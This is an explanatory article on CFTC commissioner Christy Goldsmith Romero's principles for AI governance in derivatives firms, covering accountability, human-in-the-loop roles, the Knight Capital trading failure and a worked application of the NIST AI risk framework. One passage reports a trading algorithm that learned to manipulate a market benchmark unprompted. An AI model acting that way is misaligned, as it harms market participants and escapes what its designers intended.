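# Christy Goldsmith Romero's principles for governing AI in regulated financial firms

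## Her role at the CFTC and what she means by responsible AI

Christy Goldsmith Romero is an American lawyer and financial regulator. According to the Atlantic Council's profile, *Christy Goldsmith Romero*, she was a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from March 2022 to May 2025. The CFTC regulates US futures, swaps and other derivatives markets. In speeches and at meetings of an expert committee she sponsored, she argued that the people and organisations that put artificial intelligence into financial markets should answer for what it does. She talked less about algorithms than about who in a firm decides to use a model and whether the regulator knows enough to question them.

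### The agency and the powers of one commissioner

A derivative is a contract that takes its value from an underlying asset at a set point in time. The asset may be a physical commodity, a stock index or an interest rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025). A wheat farmer can sell a futures contract in spring to fix a price for the autumn harvest, and an airline can fix its fuel costs before it sells tickets. Because so many ordinary prices depend on these contracts, problems in the market affect people who have never traded one. Much of Goldsmith Romero's argument is based on that fact.

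The CFTC pursues fraud and manipulation. According to the CFTC's *Jurisdiction over Derivatives*, it has also brought cases over poor risk management, missing reports, trading outside registered exchanges and failure to register. In its 2024 report on AI, her expert panel, the CFTC Technology Advisory Committee, used "CFTC-registered entities" to mean the firms the agency oversees. The term covers exchanges, clearinghouses (which stand between buyer and seller and cover the loss if one of them defaults), futures brokers, swap dealers, funds, advisers and retail currency dealers. Banks are included when they act as brokers or swap dealers.

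The CFTC is designed to have five commissioners. The President appoints them, with Senate confirmation, to staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. One is chairman, and the chairman's office oversees the divisions that administer and enforce the law, according to the CFTC. The other four each have a vote, a small staff and a public platform. They can sponsor an advisory committee and try to persuade their colleagues, but none can issue a rule alone.

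Goldsmith Romero got furthest with cyber resilience, a firm's ability to withstand a cyberattack and recover from it. She led the drafting of the CFTC's first proposed rule on the subject for banks and brokers, which won a 5–0 vote, but the Commission had not finished the rule when she left. On AI she did not get as far as a proposed rule. She looked back on this work at a farewell event at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 27 May 2025, where she worried that a single-member commission would lose the "push and pull" between people of different backgrounds. By early 2026 the chairman was the only commissioner left, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. The automated Brookings transcript, *The Future of Financial Services Regulation*, has the wrong date on its cover, 1 March 2023; the Brookings event page (2025) gives the correct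 one.

### From the bank bailout to AI

She approached AI as a matter of financial stability because of her earlier career. She worked in the enforcement division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of stocks and bonds, and was counsel to its chairman when the 2008 crisis hit. She moved to the Treasury Department in 2009, where she became Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the watchdog over the bank bailout, in 2012. Georgetown Law, where she now teaches, credits the office with recovering $11.4 billion. In her *Farewell Remarks By CFTC Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2025), she said the office's investigations led to criminal charges against 465 defendants, including 76 bankers who went to prison.

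She set out what she had learned from that work in *Remarks of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2023), a speech to the Consumer Federation of America on 16 November. It came near the fifteenth anniversary of "Citi Weekend", when regulators decided to rescue Citigroup. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had told the watchdog that a Citigroup failure could block access to cash machines and stop many companies from issuing paychecks. Ordinary people had no part in the bank's risk-taking, but they stood to lose from its collapse and, as taxpayers, backed its rescue. She concluded that financial stability is "foundational" for consumer protection. Fair contracts and clear disclosures do not protect a customer whose employer cannot make payroll.

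The other half of the argument is about timing. Timothy Geithner, as Treasury Secretary, had told the watchdog's auditors that nobody can judge what is systemic until they know "the nature of the shock". Goldsmith Romero took this as a reason to keep safeguards in place during calm years, since a regulator who waits for proof that a weakness matters may not get it until a crisis. She included AI among the emerging risks that regulators should study early. If they did not keep pace with technology, she said, "the most vulnerable will suffer". Two months earlier, in *Modernizing Investor Protection for the Digital Age* (2023), she had urged state securities regulators to keep pace. She repeated the warning at Brookings, where she said that government is always behind on technology but can narrow the gap by bringing in experts.

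Her argument from the 2008 crisis to AI is an analogy, and she cited no case in which an AI system had destabilised a market. She said one might do so through algorithmic trading, trade settlement, collateral management or margin calls (demands for more collateral when a position loses value). She also cited a warning from Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, that firms relying on a few AI models could behave like a herd.

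One objection to caution is that it can hold back AI that helps consumers by detecting fraud or cutting costs. Goldsmith Romero accepted that AI had such benefits. She answered industry groups that put innovation first with an argument from Janet Yellen, then the Treasury Secretary, that a stable financial system is a prerequisite for innovation and growth. This argument supports caution in general but doesn't show how much caution a given use of AI deserves.

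### What she said, and when

She kept up with technology mainly through the Technology Advisory Committee. The CFTC had created it in 1999 and let it go dormant. She re-established it in September 2022 and recruited specialists in AI, cybersecurity and digital assets. She recalled that many of the AI experts did not know what the CFTC was. AI was on the agenda of every meeting, and she made most of her statements about it in her opening remarks.

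Goldsmith Romero read out a definition of responsible AI and introduced a panel of experts on it in her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero at the Technology Advisory Committee* of 22 March 2023. In her *Opening Statement* of 18 July 2023, she distinguished generative AI, the new kind that produces text and images, from older AI, and asked how firms make decisions about AI and who makes them. That November, she told the Consumer Federation of America that governance, meaning a firm's arrangements for who decides and who is accountable for the result, was "a critical issue". In her *Opening Statement* of 8 January 2024, she urged regulators to consider how to hold humans and organisations accountable, and warned of someone "blindly deploying" a model that causes harm. In her *Opening Statement* of 2 May 2024, at a meeting billed as "AI Day", she presented the committee's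 draft report as work that firms and regulators should take seriously. At Brookings on 27 May 2025, she recalled the committee's advice on new rules and said she would have liked to do "a lot more on AI".

Within the first year, then, her emphasis moved from what good AI looks like to who takes the decision to use it.

At Brookings she often relayed other people's views, which are easy to mistake for her own. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted her as saying that AI had been around the financial markets for years and that its evolution was what needed attention. In the transcript she attributes this view to the experts on her committee. She plainly agreed with them, since she had made much the same point in July 2023. Her teaching at Georgetown includes AI in finance, but the press appearances the law school lists since she left the CFTC are about betting and cryptocurrency.

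### Defining responsible AI

In March 2023, Goldsmith Romero read out a two-paragraph definition of responsible AI. It called for algorithms whose logic people can understand and audit, unbiased and representative training data, and protection against fraud, market manipulation and breaches of privacy. She then said that ChatGPT had written it word for word, and that it seemed "pretty spot on".

The episode counts slightly against the definition. A chatbot could produce it on request because the phrases were already in wide use, and hardly anyone in finance would dispute them. They don't specify what a firm has to do. When Goldsmith Romero gave a definition in her own name that November, she again spoke of aligning AI with the interests of stakeholders, and of using it in a way that "minimizes the potential for harm to individuals and communities". The quoted words are ChatGPT's, though she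 did not mention the chatbot this time. She added some harms of her own, including disinformation and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

The committee report has a tighter definition. Its drafters cited IBM for it, and IBM's head of AI ethics, Francesca Rossi, was one of them. They listed five properties, which are easiest to grasp with a financial case for each:

- Fairness: the system does not make discriminatory decisions or recommendations. A lender's credit model should not reject applicants from one group while accepting equally creditworthy applicants from another.
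- Robustness: the system is not vulnerable to attacks on its performance. A fraud detector should keep working when criminals disguise their transfers as routine payments.
- Transparency: the developer shares how it designed and built the system and what tests it ran. A fund that buys a trading model should be able to see how the model did in trials on past prices.
- Explainability: the system can give users and other interested parties an account of what led to an output. A clearinghouse should be able to tell a member why its model doubled that member's margin call.
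- Privacy: developers and users of the system protect personal information. A broker's chatbot should not disclose one customer's positions to another.

Transparency differs from explainability because a firm can hand over complete records of how it built a model and still be unable to explain an individual decision the model made. The definition of robustness is narrow for finance, since a trading model can fail without being attacked when prices move in a way that its training data never contained. The committee knew this and listed flash crashes among the risks in its findings, according to the CFTC's (2024) announcement of the release, but flash crashes don't fit under any of the five headings.

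Goldsmith Romero's own list on AI Day differed slightly from the committee's. She named fairness, transparency, explainability, safety and security, but not privacy. She also called governance a "critical component" of ensuring responsible AI. This addition matters more than the differences between the lists because the committee's five properties describe a system and how people build and use it. A firm could adopt them all as policy without assigning a particular person to check compliance.

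### Who wrote the committee report

Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings and Todd Smith of the National Futures Association, the self-regulatory body of the US derivatives industry, co-chaired the thirteen-member subcommittee that drafted the report. The other members included professors of law and computer science, a Treasury official, the founder of a cybersecurity firm, analysts from two public-interest groups, and executives from a stock-trading firm and from digital-currency companies. The mix of viewpoints was deliberate and broad, but no member came from an exchange, a clearinghouse or a large bank. The subcommittee admitted that it lacked direct knowledge of the registered entities then using AI. It worked partly from hypothetical cases, so the report is a better guide to what could go wrong than to what firms were doing in 2024.

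The committee's report, released on 2 May 2024, makes five recommendations to the Commission. They are not binding, because an advisory committee can only recommend. The CFTC attached its usual notice that such committees' views do not necessarily reflect those of the Commission, its staff or the US government.

### Principles-based regulation

Advice of this kind can still be useful to firms, because the CFTC leaves them to work out much of how to comply. Aaron Klein, the economist who interviewed Goldsmith Romero at Brookings, raised the common charge that some people want the CFTC to oversee cryptocurrency because they think it is the easier regulator. She replied that the agency is "principles-based" and does not tell every company to do everything the same way, because the right method depends on the company. This puts a burden on the company (the automated transcript has "country"),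 and supervisors then check that it is doing what it should.

Under this approach, for example, a swap dealer's duty to manage its trading risks stays the same whether a person or a model picks the trades. The dealer chooses how to test the model and what limits to set on it, and supervisors examine whether those tests and limits work.

As evidence that this is not soft regulation, Goldsmith Romero said the CFTC's markets had stayed strong. Klein was doubtful. He recalled that Brooksley Born, a former head of the CFTC, had wanted to regulate derivatives far more aggressively before the 2008 crisis, and that the Federal Reserve, with help from the Treasury, had pushed her aside. He thought a regulator's foresight and its standing in Washington were what mattered, and that calling regulation "strong" or "weak" missed this. His example concerns rules that never came into force, so it does not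 show that principles-based supervision fails where it exists. A good record in derivatives markets also does not show that supervisors would recognise a bad AI model. If the firm picks the method, someone at the agency has to know enough to tell a sound method from one that only looks sound, which is why Goldsmith Romero spent so much of her time recruiting people who could explain the technology.

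## Who answers for an AI system and where a person must step in

A supervisor who wants to question a firm about its AI needs someone at the firm who can answer. Goldsmith Romero's first principle places responsibility for AI on the people and organisations that design and deploy it. To guard against the blind deployment she warned of in January 2024, she asked regulators to consider governance requirements for whoever decides to deploy it.

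One company often designs an AI system and another deploys it. A futures broker may rent its model from a technology firm that the CFTC does not regulate, so in practice the CFTC may be able to act only against the broker. The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee warned in its report that registered firms may have little bargaining power with large suppliers. Goldsmith Romero said that those who bring AI into regulated finance have to follow existing laws. On that view, a broker cannot excuse a bad margin call by blaming its supplier. She also said that accountability requires transparency, so that people can spot a bad outcome before it does harm.

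### From questions to a procedure

Goldsmith Romero mostly framed governance as questions. In 2023, she asked about who makes the decisions. At the Brookings Institution in 2025, she added a longer list, recalling her committee's advice: whether there is a risk committee, how executives take part, who decides which risks to accept, and who makes sure that the use of AI stays responsible.

She did not arrange these questions into steps. For a broker that wants a model to set its customers' margin, they might work like this:

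1. The margin desk writes down what the model is for, what data it uses and how it could fail. A risk committee examines the tests and can ask for more.
2. Senior executives decide how much risk to accept and turn the decision into a number, such as the largest increase in margin that the model may impose without a person's approval.
3. One named executive approves the deployment and answers for it.
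4. A risk officer outside the margin desk compares the model's decisions with what happens, and has the authority to switch it off. A major change to the model sends it back to the risk committee.

Keeping the risk officer independent is the hard part. The committee wrote that a firm needs people from risk management, compliance, information systems and the business side to manage AI well, but that the business side may try to influence or override the others. The margin desk, for example, knows the model best but also has the most to gain from keeping it running. The committee wanted overseers to have suitable qualifications and training, and the staff who work most closely with a system to have a clear duty to report problems.

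### Where she wanted strong governance

In her November 2023 speech, Goldsmith Romero asked for strong governance of the four uses of AI that she thought could affect financial stability, and of its use in investment advice, where a firm may have a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. She did not describe how these uses could fail. The committee's lists of risks, which cover broader business functions, suggest the following failures.

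| Use | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | A model that fits past prices too closely fails when the market changes. Firms with similar models all sell at once and deepen a crash. |
| Trade settlement | A model that checks trades invents a detail or misses a mismatch, and the wrong amount changes hands. An outage at the AI supplier holds up settlement. |
| Margin calls | A model raises a customer's margin for no reason that anyone can give, or consistently demands more from minority-owned firms. |
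| Collateral management | A criminal plants a false news story about a bank, and a model that monitors the news moves collateral out of it. |
| Investment advice | A chatbot presents a false statement about a product as fact. The firm cannot show why a recommendation suited the customer. |

An AI system can fail without anyone making a mistake or intending harm. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist on the committee, showed the committee a trading strategy that had learned to manipulate a market benchmark although its designer had not directed it to. If a firm ran such a strategy, investigators might find that nobody had meant to manipulate anything, but they could still find the person who approved it and ask what tests that person had seen.

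### In, on and over the loop

Human judgment has a place both in approving an AI system before launch and in running it. At Brookings, Goldsmith Romero named "humans in the loop" and "humans over the loop" as concepts that people need to understand. The committee provided the detailed analysis, though her endorsement in the CFTC announcement specifically mentioned the role of humans.

The committee uses "in the loop" for a person who takes an active part in decisions as the system makes them, "on the loop" for one who watches the system but takes no real-time part, and "over the loop" for one who signs off on its decisions. If a clearinghouse uses a model to calculate margin calls, a risk manager in the loop works on each call with the model and can change the inputs. A manager on the loop watches the calls go out and looks into odd patterns. A manager over the loop approves or rejects each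 finished calculation.

The committee treated all three as versions of "human-in-the-loop", so a firm that says it has a human in the loop tells its supervisor very little. In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) made a similar point about the many roles a person might play. They urged regulators to choose among those roles deliberately and warned against placing a person in the loop carelessly.

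The right arrangement depends first on how much harm a mistake would do and how complex the decision is, factors the committee took from Amazon Web Services and the AI company Faculty.ai. Less harmful mistakes and simpler problems need less oversight. Speed also matters, because high-frequency trading algorithms act within thousandths or millionths of a second. Another factor is the volume of output. The committee's example was Google's Gemini model, which produced far too many images for people to check each one. Its inaccurate images led to a $90 billion fall in the parent company's market value. People may do better than a model, however, when data is scarce or poor.

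Oversight also takes staff time, and a supervisor may block a good trade that looks bad. The committee admitted there was little research on when and how to involve a person.

The factors give clear answers in the easy cases. A person should approve a clearinghouse's decision to double a large member's margin, because there is usually time to review it and a mistake could push the member into default. A chatbot that answers routine questions about opening an account needs only spot checks. High-frequency trading is much harder, because a mistake can ruin the firm and nobody can review the trades one by one.

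### Knight Capital

The committee's example of such a mistake is a trading failure at Knight Capital that did not involve AI. On 1 August 2012, a faulty algorithm at the firm, then one of the largest traders of US shares, placed about $7 billion of mistaken orders in more than 150 stocks in under an hour. Knight lost $460 million and agreed to a takeover that December.

The fault began with a software update, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A technician failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the missed server, the switch turned Power Peg back on. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order,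 but an untested change in 2005 had broken its count of shares traded, so the server kept sending orders. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades.

The committee suggested that a high-frequency system should notify a supervisor at a set threshold and need a manual override to go past it. If the threshold were $100 million, for example, and Knight's $7 billion of orders had gone out over a full hour, the system would have averaged about $117 million a minute and hit the threshold within the first minute.

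The SEC's figures imply an even faster pace. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short, meaning sold without owning them. That makes $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute, which would have reached the limit in roughly 40 seconds. These are net positions, while the committee wrote of "orders", but the orders behind them must have been worth at least as much. The 40-second estimate assumes a steady pace, and the real pace was probably uneven.

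Knight lost about 7% of the value of those positions. The same percentage of $100 million would have been about $7 million. The firm had survived a loss slightly larger than $7 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly generated price quotes from leftover test data.

The SEC found that senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up at the market open, although the committee presented Knight as a case of trading without human supervision. The position was in an account with a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in under a second at the average pace. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

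Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When staff later tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

In the committee's terms, Knight had people on the loop, but it also needed an automatic stop. A machine can halt orders in time, and a person can then decide whether to restart them. Orders should stay halted by default, since people under pressure can easily make a fault worse if they do not yet understand it. The SEC said Knight should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

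Controls of this kind should carry over to AI trading. In the transcript of the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), Commissioner Caroline Pham suggested that firms deploying AI could look to the existing controls on algorithmic trading. But a dollar limit catches only the failures that show up as large positions. A model that gives slightly bad advice to thousands of customers, or charges some of them too much margin, could run for months without reaching the limit, so someone has to notice the pattern.

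### How well people oversee AI

The committee wrote that human oversight is no cure-all, and that overseers are unreliable in practice because they may lack competence, have bad incentives, or get tired or bored. They may also rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions this bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

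In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The European Commission (2024) reports that they largely ignored the AI's advice rather than simply deferring to it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

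The result is most relevant to credit and the treatment of customers. It is weak evidence about whether a trader would notice a runaway algorithm. For lenders, it suggests that choosing a fairer model does more good than adding a reviewer to a biased one, which makes the decision to deploy a model more important. Lenders may still need people, since a case study of loan approvals by the Berlin research institute HIIG found human judgment indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

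Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, objects to the phrase "human in the loop". In a speech summarised by Gundani (2025) in *A CFTC Commissioner's and Legal Scholar's Perspectives on AI and Regulatory Accountability*, she argued that the phrase reduces human judgment to approving a machine's output after the fact. She sees reviewing a draft as a different activity from writing one, because people work out what they think as they write. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling gave the example of a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to delete half of all federal regulations with AI, in which lawyers would have spent 30 minutes on each rule.

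Dooling was talking about government agencies, which have a legal duty to give reasons for their rules. A trading firm doesn't have to give reasons for each order, and Dooling accepted automated fines for simple offences such as speeding. Her criticism is therefore a weak objection to an automatic limit on an order router. It is a stronger objection to an investment adviser signing recommendations that a model wrote, or a risk committee approving a new system after skimming an AI-written assessment of it. In both cases the customer or the regulator is relying on someone having thought the matter through.

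The quality of a review also depends on what the reviewer has to work with. Spatola (2026) argued in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that public institutions should ask whether they preserve the practical conditions for human judgment, not only whether a person remains in the workflow. Knight's staff lacked those conditions because their screen was late and did not show the limits.

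### What survives of her position

In July 2023, Goldsmith Romero asked whether AI might remove some human judgment that is worth keeping, and said she saw the value of human judgment in the CFTC's own surveillance and data analysis. She never claimed that a human in the loop makes an AI system safe, so her view is compatible with the evidence on poor oversight. But that evidence does mean a firm shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has checked that the reviewer catches mistakes. A lender could do this by mixing known errors into the reviewer's cases and counting how many get through.

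Her accountability principle holds up best because it does not depend on the overseer doing a good job. If a loan officer misses a discriminatory recommendation, the lender still answers for it. The principle also covers organisations as well as individuals, which makes it harder to blame whoever touched the system last. At Knight, a technician missed a server, but the firm had neither required anyone to check the work nor connected its limits to an automatic stop. Arthur Sidney, an attorney who advises on AI governance, similarly argued that government agencies should settle chains of responsibility before deployment and name officials with the power to suspend a system.

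Her case for governance needs more care, since Knight had a good deal of governance on paper and could truthfully have told a regulator that its executives were involved. The SEC order describes written supervisory procedures, periodic reviews and a yearly certificate from the chief executive, backed by statements from eight senior employees. The chief executive was supposed to certify that Knight's controls complied with the SEC's rule on market access, but missed a drafting error and certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In the reviews behind the certificate, Knight had never considered whether it needed controls in case its order router malfunctioned.

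## How a firm finds and controls AI risks with the NIST framework

Goldsmith Romero wanted firms to understand their AI systems and to know who was in charge of them. In January 2024, she called for transparency "rather than a black box" when a firm designs and launches an AI system and while it is running. Taken with her 2023 speeches, this means a firm should be able to show how the system was designed, what data went into it, why it gave a particular output, and how staff would notice a problem before it hurt anyone.

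### Transparent, explainable and auditable

In July 2023, Goldsmith Romero asked for AI that is transparent and explainable in a way that humans can audit. Transparency, explainability and auditability each require different evidence. Suppose a futures broker uses a model to detect spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to move the price. Transparency requires records of the model's data, tests and later changes. Explainability requires the broker to say why the model flagged a particular trader, perhaps because she cancelled nearly all her large orders within a second. Auditability means that an outsider can check both the records and the explanation independently. An examiner might run the trader's orders through the same version of the model to see whether it flags her again, which is possible only if the broker has kept the orders and that version.

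The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, distinguishes three terms in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Transparency is about what happened in a system, explainability is about how the system reached a decision, and interpretability is about why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee's "explainability" covers roughly the last two. The difference matters to a firm that uses both documents, because a technical account of how the model works might meet NIST's definition of explainability without helping the trader understand why the model flagged her.

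NIST acknowledges that a firm may have to give up some accuracy to get a model it can interpret, and that disclosure can expose trade secrets. A transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, though these faults are much harder to find in an opaque one. A broker that rents its model may not have the records. The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee quoted a warning from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators, that users of some generative models may not know which sources an output is based on.

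### Four risks and their warning signs

The committee sorted AI risks by business function in an appendix to its report. Dependence on a few AI suppliers is the only risk listed under all five functions, and the only one listed for compliance and the back office. The appendix is a useful starting point but incomplete. It does not name hallucination, the presentation of false output as fact, although the body of the report lists it for four of the five functions. A firm that relied on the appendix alone could overlook this obvious fault in a customer chatbot.

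Goldsmith Romero said in July 2023 that unbiased and representative data had "never been more important". A model learns from past examples, so it copies any unfairness in them and does badly on cases they leave out. The committee gave the example of facial recognition systems, which make more errors on non-white faces when trained mostly on white faces, and on non-Asian faces when trained mostly on Asian faces.

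In derivatives, the training data may leave out some market conditions. A clearinghouse that trains a margin model on years of stable natural gas prices may collect too little margin before a cold snap, then demand much more just when its members are short of cash. The committee also thought a swap dealer's model might become biased towards the trading desk's interests.

An average error rate can hide differences between market conditions or groups of customers, so the clearinghouse should compare errors on calm and volatile days, and a broker should compare them across groups of customers. The committee also relayed advice from the consultancy Deloitte to scan incoming data automatically for missing values, outliers and changes in volatility.

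People still have to decide which differences are unfair. In the transcript of the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) "AI Day"* (2024), Sunayna Tuteja, the Federal Reserve's chief innovation officer, said that telling engineers to build a model without bias raises the question "bias according to whom?" For example, a firm can sensibly charge more margin on riskier positions, but it needs to explain why it charges one group more than another for the same positions.

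The source for the risk of **hallucination** is the committee's report, not Goldsmith Romero's speeches. A language model learns from large amounts of text how to generate a response to a prompt, and it can produce a plausible answer without looking anything up. This is why, as the committee noted, it can generate false content even if all its training data is true, so cleaning the data is not enough to prevent hallucination.

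Suppose a swap dealer's back office uses a model to summarise trade confirmations, and one confirmation lacks a payment date. The model may fill in the usual date for such contracts. The dealer would notice the mistake when its records didn't match the other party's, but it could catch it sooner if ordinary software compared every date and amount in the summary with the original confirmation.

**Opaque models.** Many AI systems contain billions of decision points, according to NIST, so nobody can trace the reason for an output by reading through them. If a dealer's hedging model suddenly halves its protection against rising interest rates, a risk manager may be unable to tell whether the model is responding to a real change in the market or to a bad price feed. The manager then has no good grounds for approving or blocking the trade.

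Two warning signs are that staff cannot explain a sample of past decisions and that a trivial change to the inputs reverses the output. Asking a language model to explain its output is not a reliable test, since the explanation may be a hallucination too.

**Reliance on a few models.** In November 2023, Goldsmith Romero linked this risk to the cost of developing AI, which limits the number of developers, and cited Gary Gensler's warning about herd behaviour. Suppose ten funds rent forecasts from the same model and each holds 1,000 crude oil contracts. When the model predicts a price fall, they try to sell 10,000 contracts at once. The resulting price drop triggers further sell signals from the model, and the funds lose far more than their tests predicted because each had assumed it would be selling alone.

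Herding, in which firms using the same AI model trade the same way at the same time, is the risk that a firm's own controls handle worst. A fund might notice that it keeps getting worse prices than its model predicted. It can also ask the supplier how many competitors use the same model, and test what happens if they all sell together. But it can't see competitors' positions, so an exchange or the CFTC is better placed to detect herding.

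After a public consultation in 2024, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Report on the Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also highlighted bias and outside suppliers, along with data privacy.

### What is in the NIST framework

Goldsmith Romero wanted the CFTC to use an existing method for managing these risks rather than invent its own. In January 2024, she asked the subcommittee to consider whether to recommend best practices such as NIST's. She said the NIST framework "allows for innovation that is responsible". On AI Day, she said financial institutions were already using it, a finding from the Treasury's consultation with 42 of them on AI and cybersecurity. She didn't say how many of the 42 used it or how thoroughly. She also wanted the CFTC to draw on other agencies' work and harmonise its approach with theirs where possible.

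NIST wrote the framework at the direction of Congress, for organisations of any size in any sector. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. NIST divides the work into four functions, then into 19 categories and then into subcategories, each describing a result for the organisation to achieve.

| Function | What the firm does | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
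| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | 19 |
| Map | Establishes what the system is for, whom it affects and how it could fail | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 22 |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat, responds to failures and plans for recovery | 13 |

At the Brookings Institution, Goldsmith Romero recalled NIST telling the committee that it had "some 67 or some number" of detailed requirements for users of AI. The framework has 72 subcategories, which are voluntary outcomes rather than requirements. Many are general, such as the organisation determining and documenting how much risk it will tolerate. NIST says the list is not a checklist and that organisations may choose from it. NIST expects most users to put governance in place first and then move on to mapping, with governance continuing throughout.

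### A chatbot that misstates margin terms

Suppose a futures broker rents a language model to answer customers' questions. One customer's account has fallen below the minimum margin, and under her agreement she has until 5 p.m. today to add money. The chatbot tells her she has until noon tomorrow. She waits, and the broker closes her position at a loss.

**Govern.** Before launch, the broker puts an executive in charge and sets a limit of one wrong answer per 1,000 margin questions. It adds the chatbot to its inventory of AI systems and plans for a failure at the supplier.

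**Map.** Staff write down who will use the chatbot, what information it lacks and what harm a wrong answer could do. They find that a mistake about a deadline is much more serious than one about opening hours. They also ask the supplier how it tested the model, since NIST warns that a developer's measures of risk may not suit the firm that deploys the system. At this point, the broker can still decide not to use the chatbot.

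**Measure.** People who did not build the chatbot ask it 500 margin questions and check the answers against customer agreements. Four are wrong, an error rate of 0.8%. If customers ask 20,000 such questions a month, the broker can expect about 160 wrong answers. If one in 20 of those leads a customer to miss a payment, that is about eight missed payments a month. At an average loss of $5,000 each, customers lose about $40,000 a month.

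The test is too small to give a precise error rate. With four errors in 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2%, or 40 to 400 wrong answers a month. Even with no errors, the upper limit would be about 0.6%, because it is roughly three divided by the number of questions. The testers would need about 3,000 questions answered without error to show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets the broker's limit of 0.1%.

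The questions also have to resemble the ones customers will ask. If only 50 of the 500 were about deadlines, and all four errors were among them, the error rate for deadlines is 8%. Few customers ask about deadlines on a quiet day, but if oil prices plunge and 1,000 of them ask, about 80 will get a wrong answer when a mistake can do the most damage.

NIST also recommends comparing AI systems with a human baseline. If the broker's staff get 1% of margin questions wrong, the chatbot looks slightly better on average. But the chatbot may give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks, while employees tend to make different mistakes from one another.

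**Manage.** Under NIST's framework, a firm can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The broker can avoid the worst of the risk by having the chatbot display the deadline clause from the customer's agreement instead of writing an answer. The other 450 test questions produced no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, so the testers need a larger sample before launch. After launch, staff check a sample of real conversations every day, and customers can report mistakes. Someone has the authority to switch the chatbot off and send customers to a telephone line. If the supplier updates the model, the broker tests it again.

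### No pass mark

The broker failed its own test only because it had chosen a strict limit. If its executives had set the limit at 1%, the original chatbot's measured rate of 0.8% would have passed, and they could have documented every step in line with the framework. NIST says it does not prescribe a tolerance for risk. It tells organisations to follow any limits that apply in their sector and to set reasonable ones where none exist. That makes sense for a document meant to cover everything from hiring to video compression, but it gives a supervisor few specific standards to enforce against a broker.

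When NIST published the framework, experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness for later. Financial institutions use the framework, which shows that it is practical but does not show that it prevents losses.

The NIST framework calls for systems that can fail safely and for attention to response times, but a high-frequency trading firm also needs to know how many orders may go out before the system stops. On AI Day, Commissioner Caroline Pham said that model risk management, which banks already use to test and control their models, was key to governing AI. Her view is compatible with the framework, which NIST intended to add to existing risk practices.

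The main reply to these objections is that a sector can adapt the framework. NIST provides for "profiles" that apply the framework to a particular use or industry. A firm can also compare a profile of its current practice with a target profile to see what is missing. The committee recommended that the CFTC consider a version for its own markets.

The Treasury released a version of the NIST framework for the whole financial sector on 19 February 2026, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). This Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework has 230 control objectives, or about three for each of NIST's subcategories. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) reports that it is for banks, insurers, investment firms and outside suppliers. A firm first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The controls are grouped by stage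 of adoption, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, so a broker with one chatbot doesn't have to do as much as a bank that uses AI throughout its business.

More than 100 financial institutions helped to develop the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, along with the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group. The institute has argued that firms need a way to turn high-level principles into daily controls, though it is recommending its own product. Many of the controls specify who is responsible and what evidence an auditor should expect, according to a paper of the same name by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The accounting firm KPMG lists US supervisors' guidance on model risk among the framework's sources. The use of that guidance partly addresses Pham's point.

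According to an anonymous online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, NIST issued a profile for generative AI in July 2024 that covers hallucination, which it calls "confabulation". NIST's website still carried version 1.0 of the main framework in August 2026, and the agency plans a formal review by 2028.

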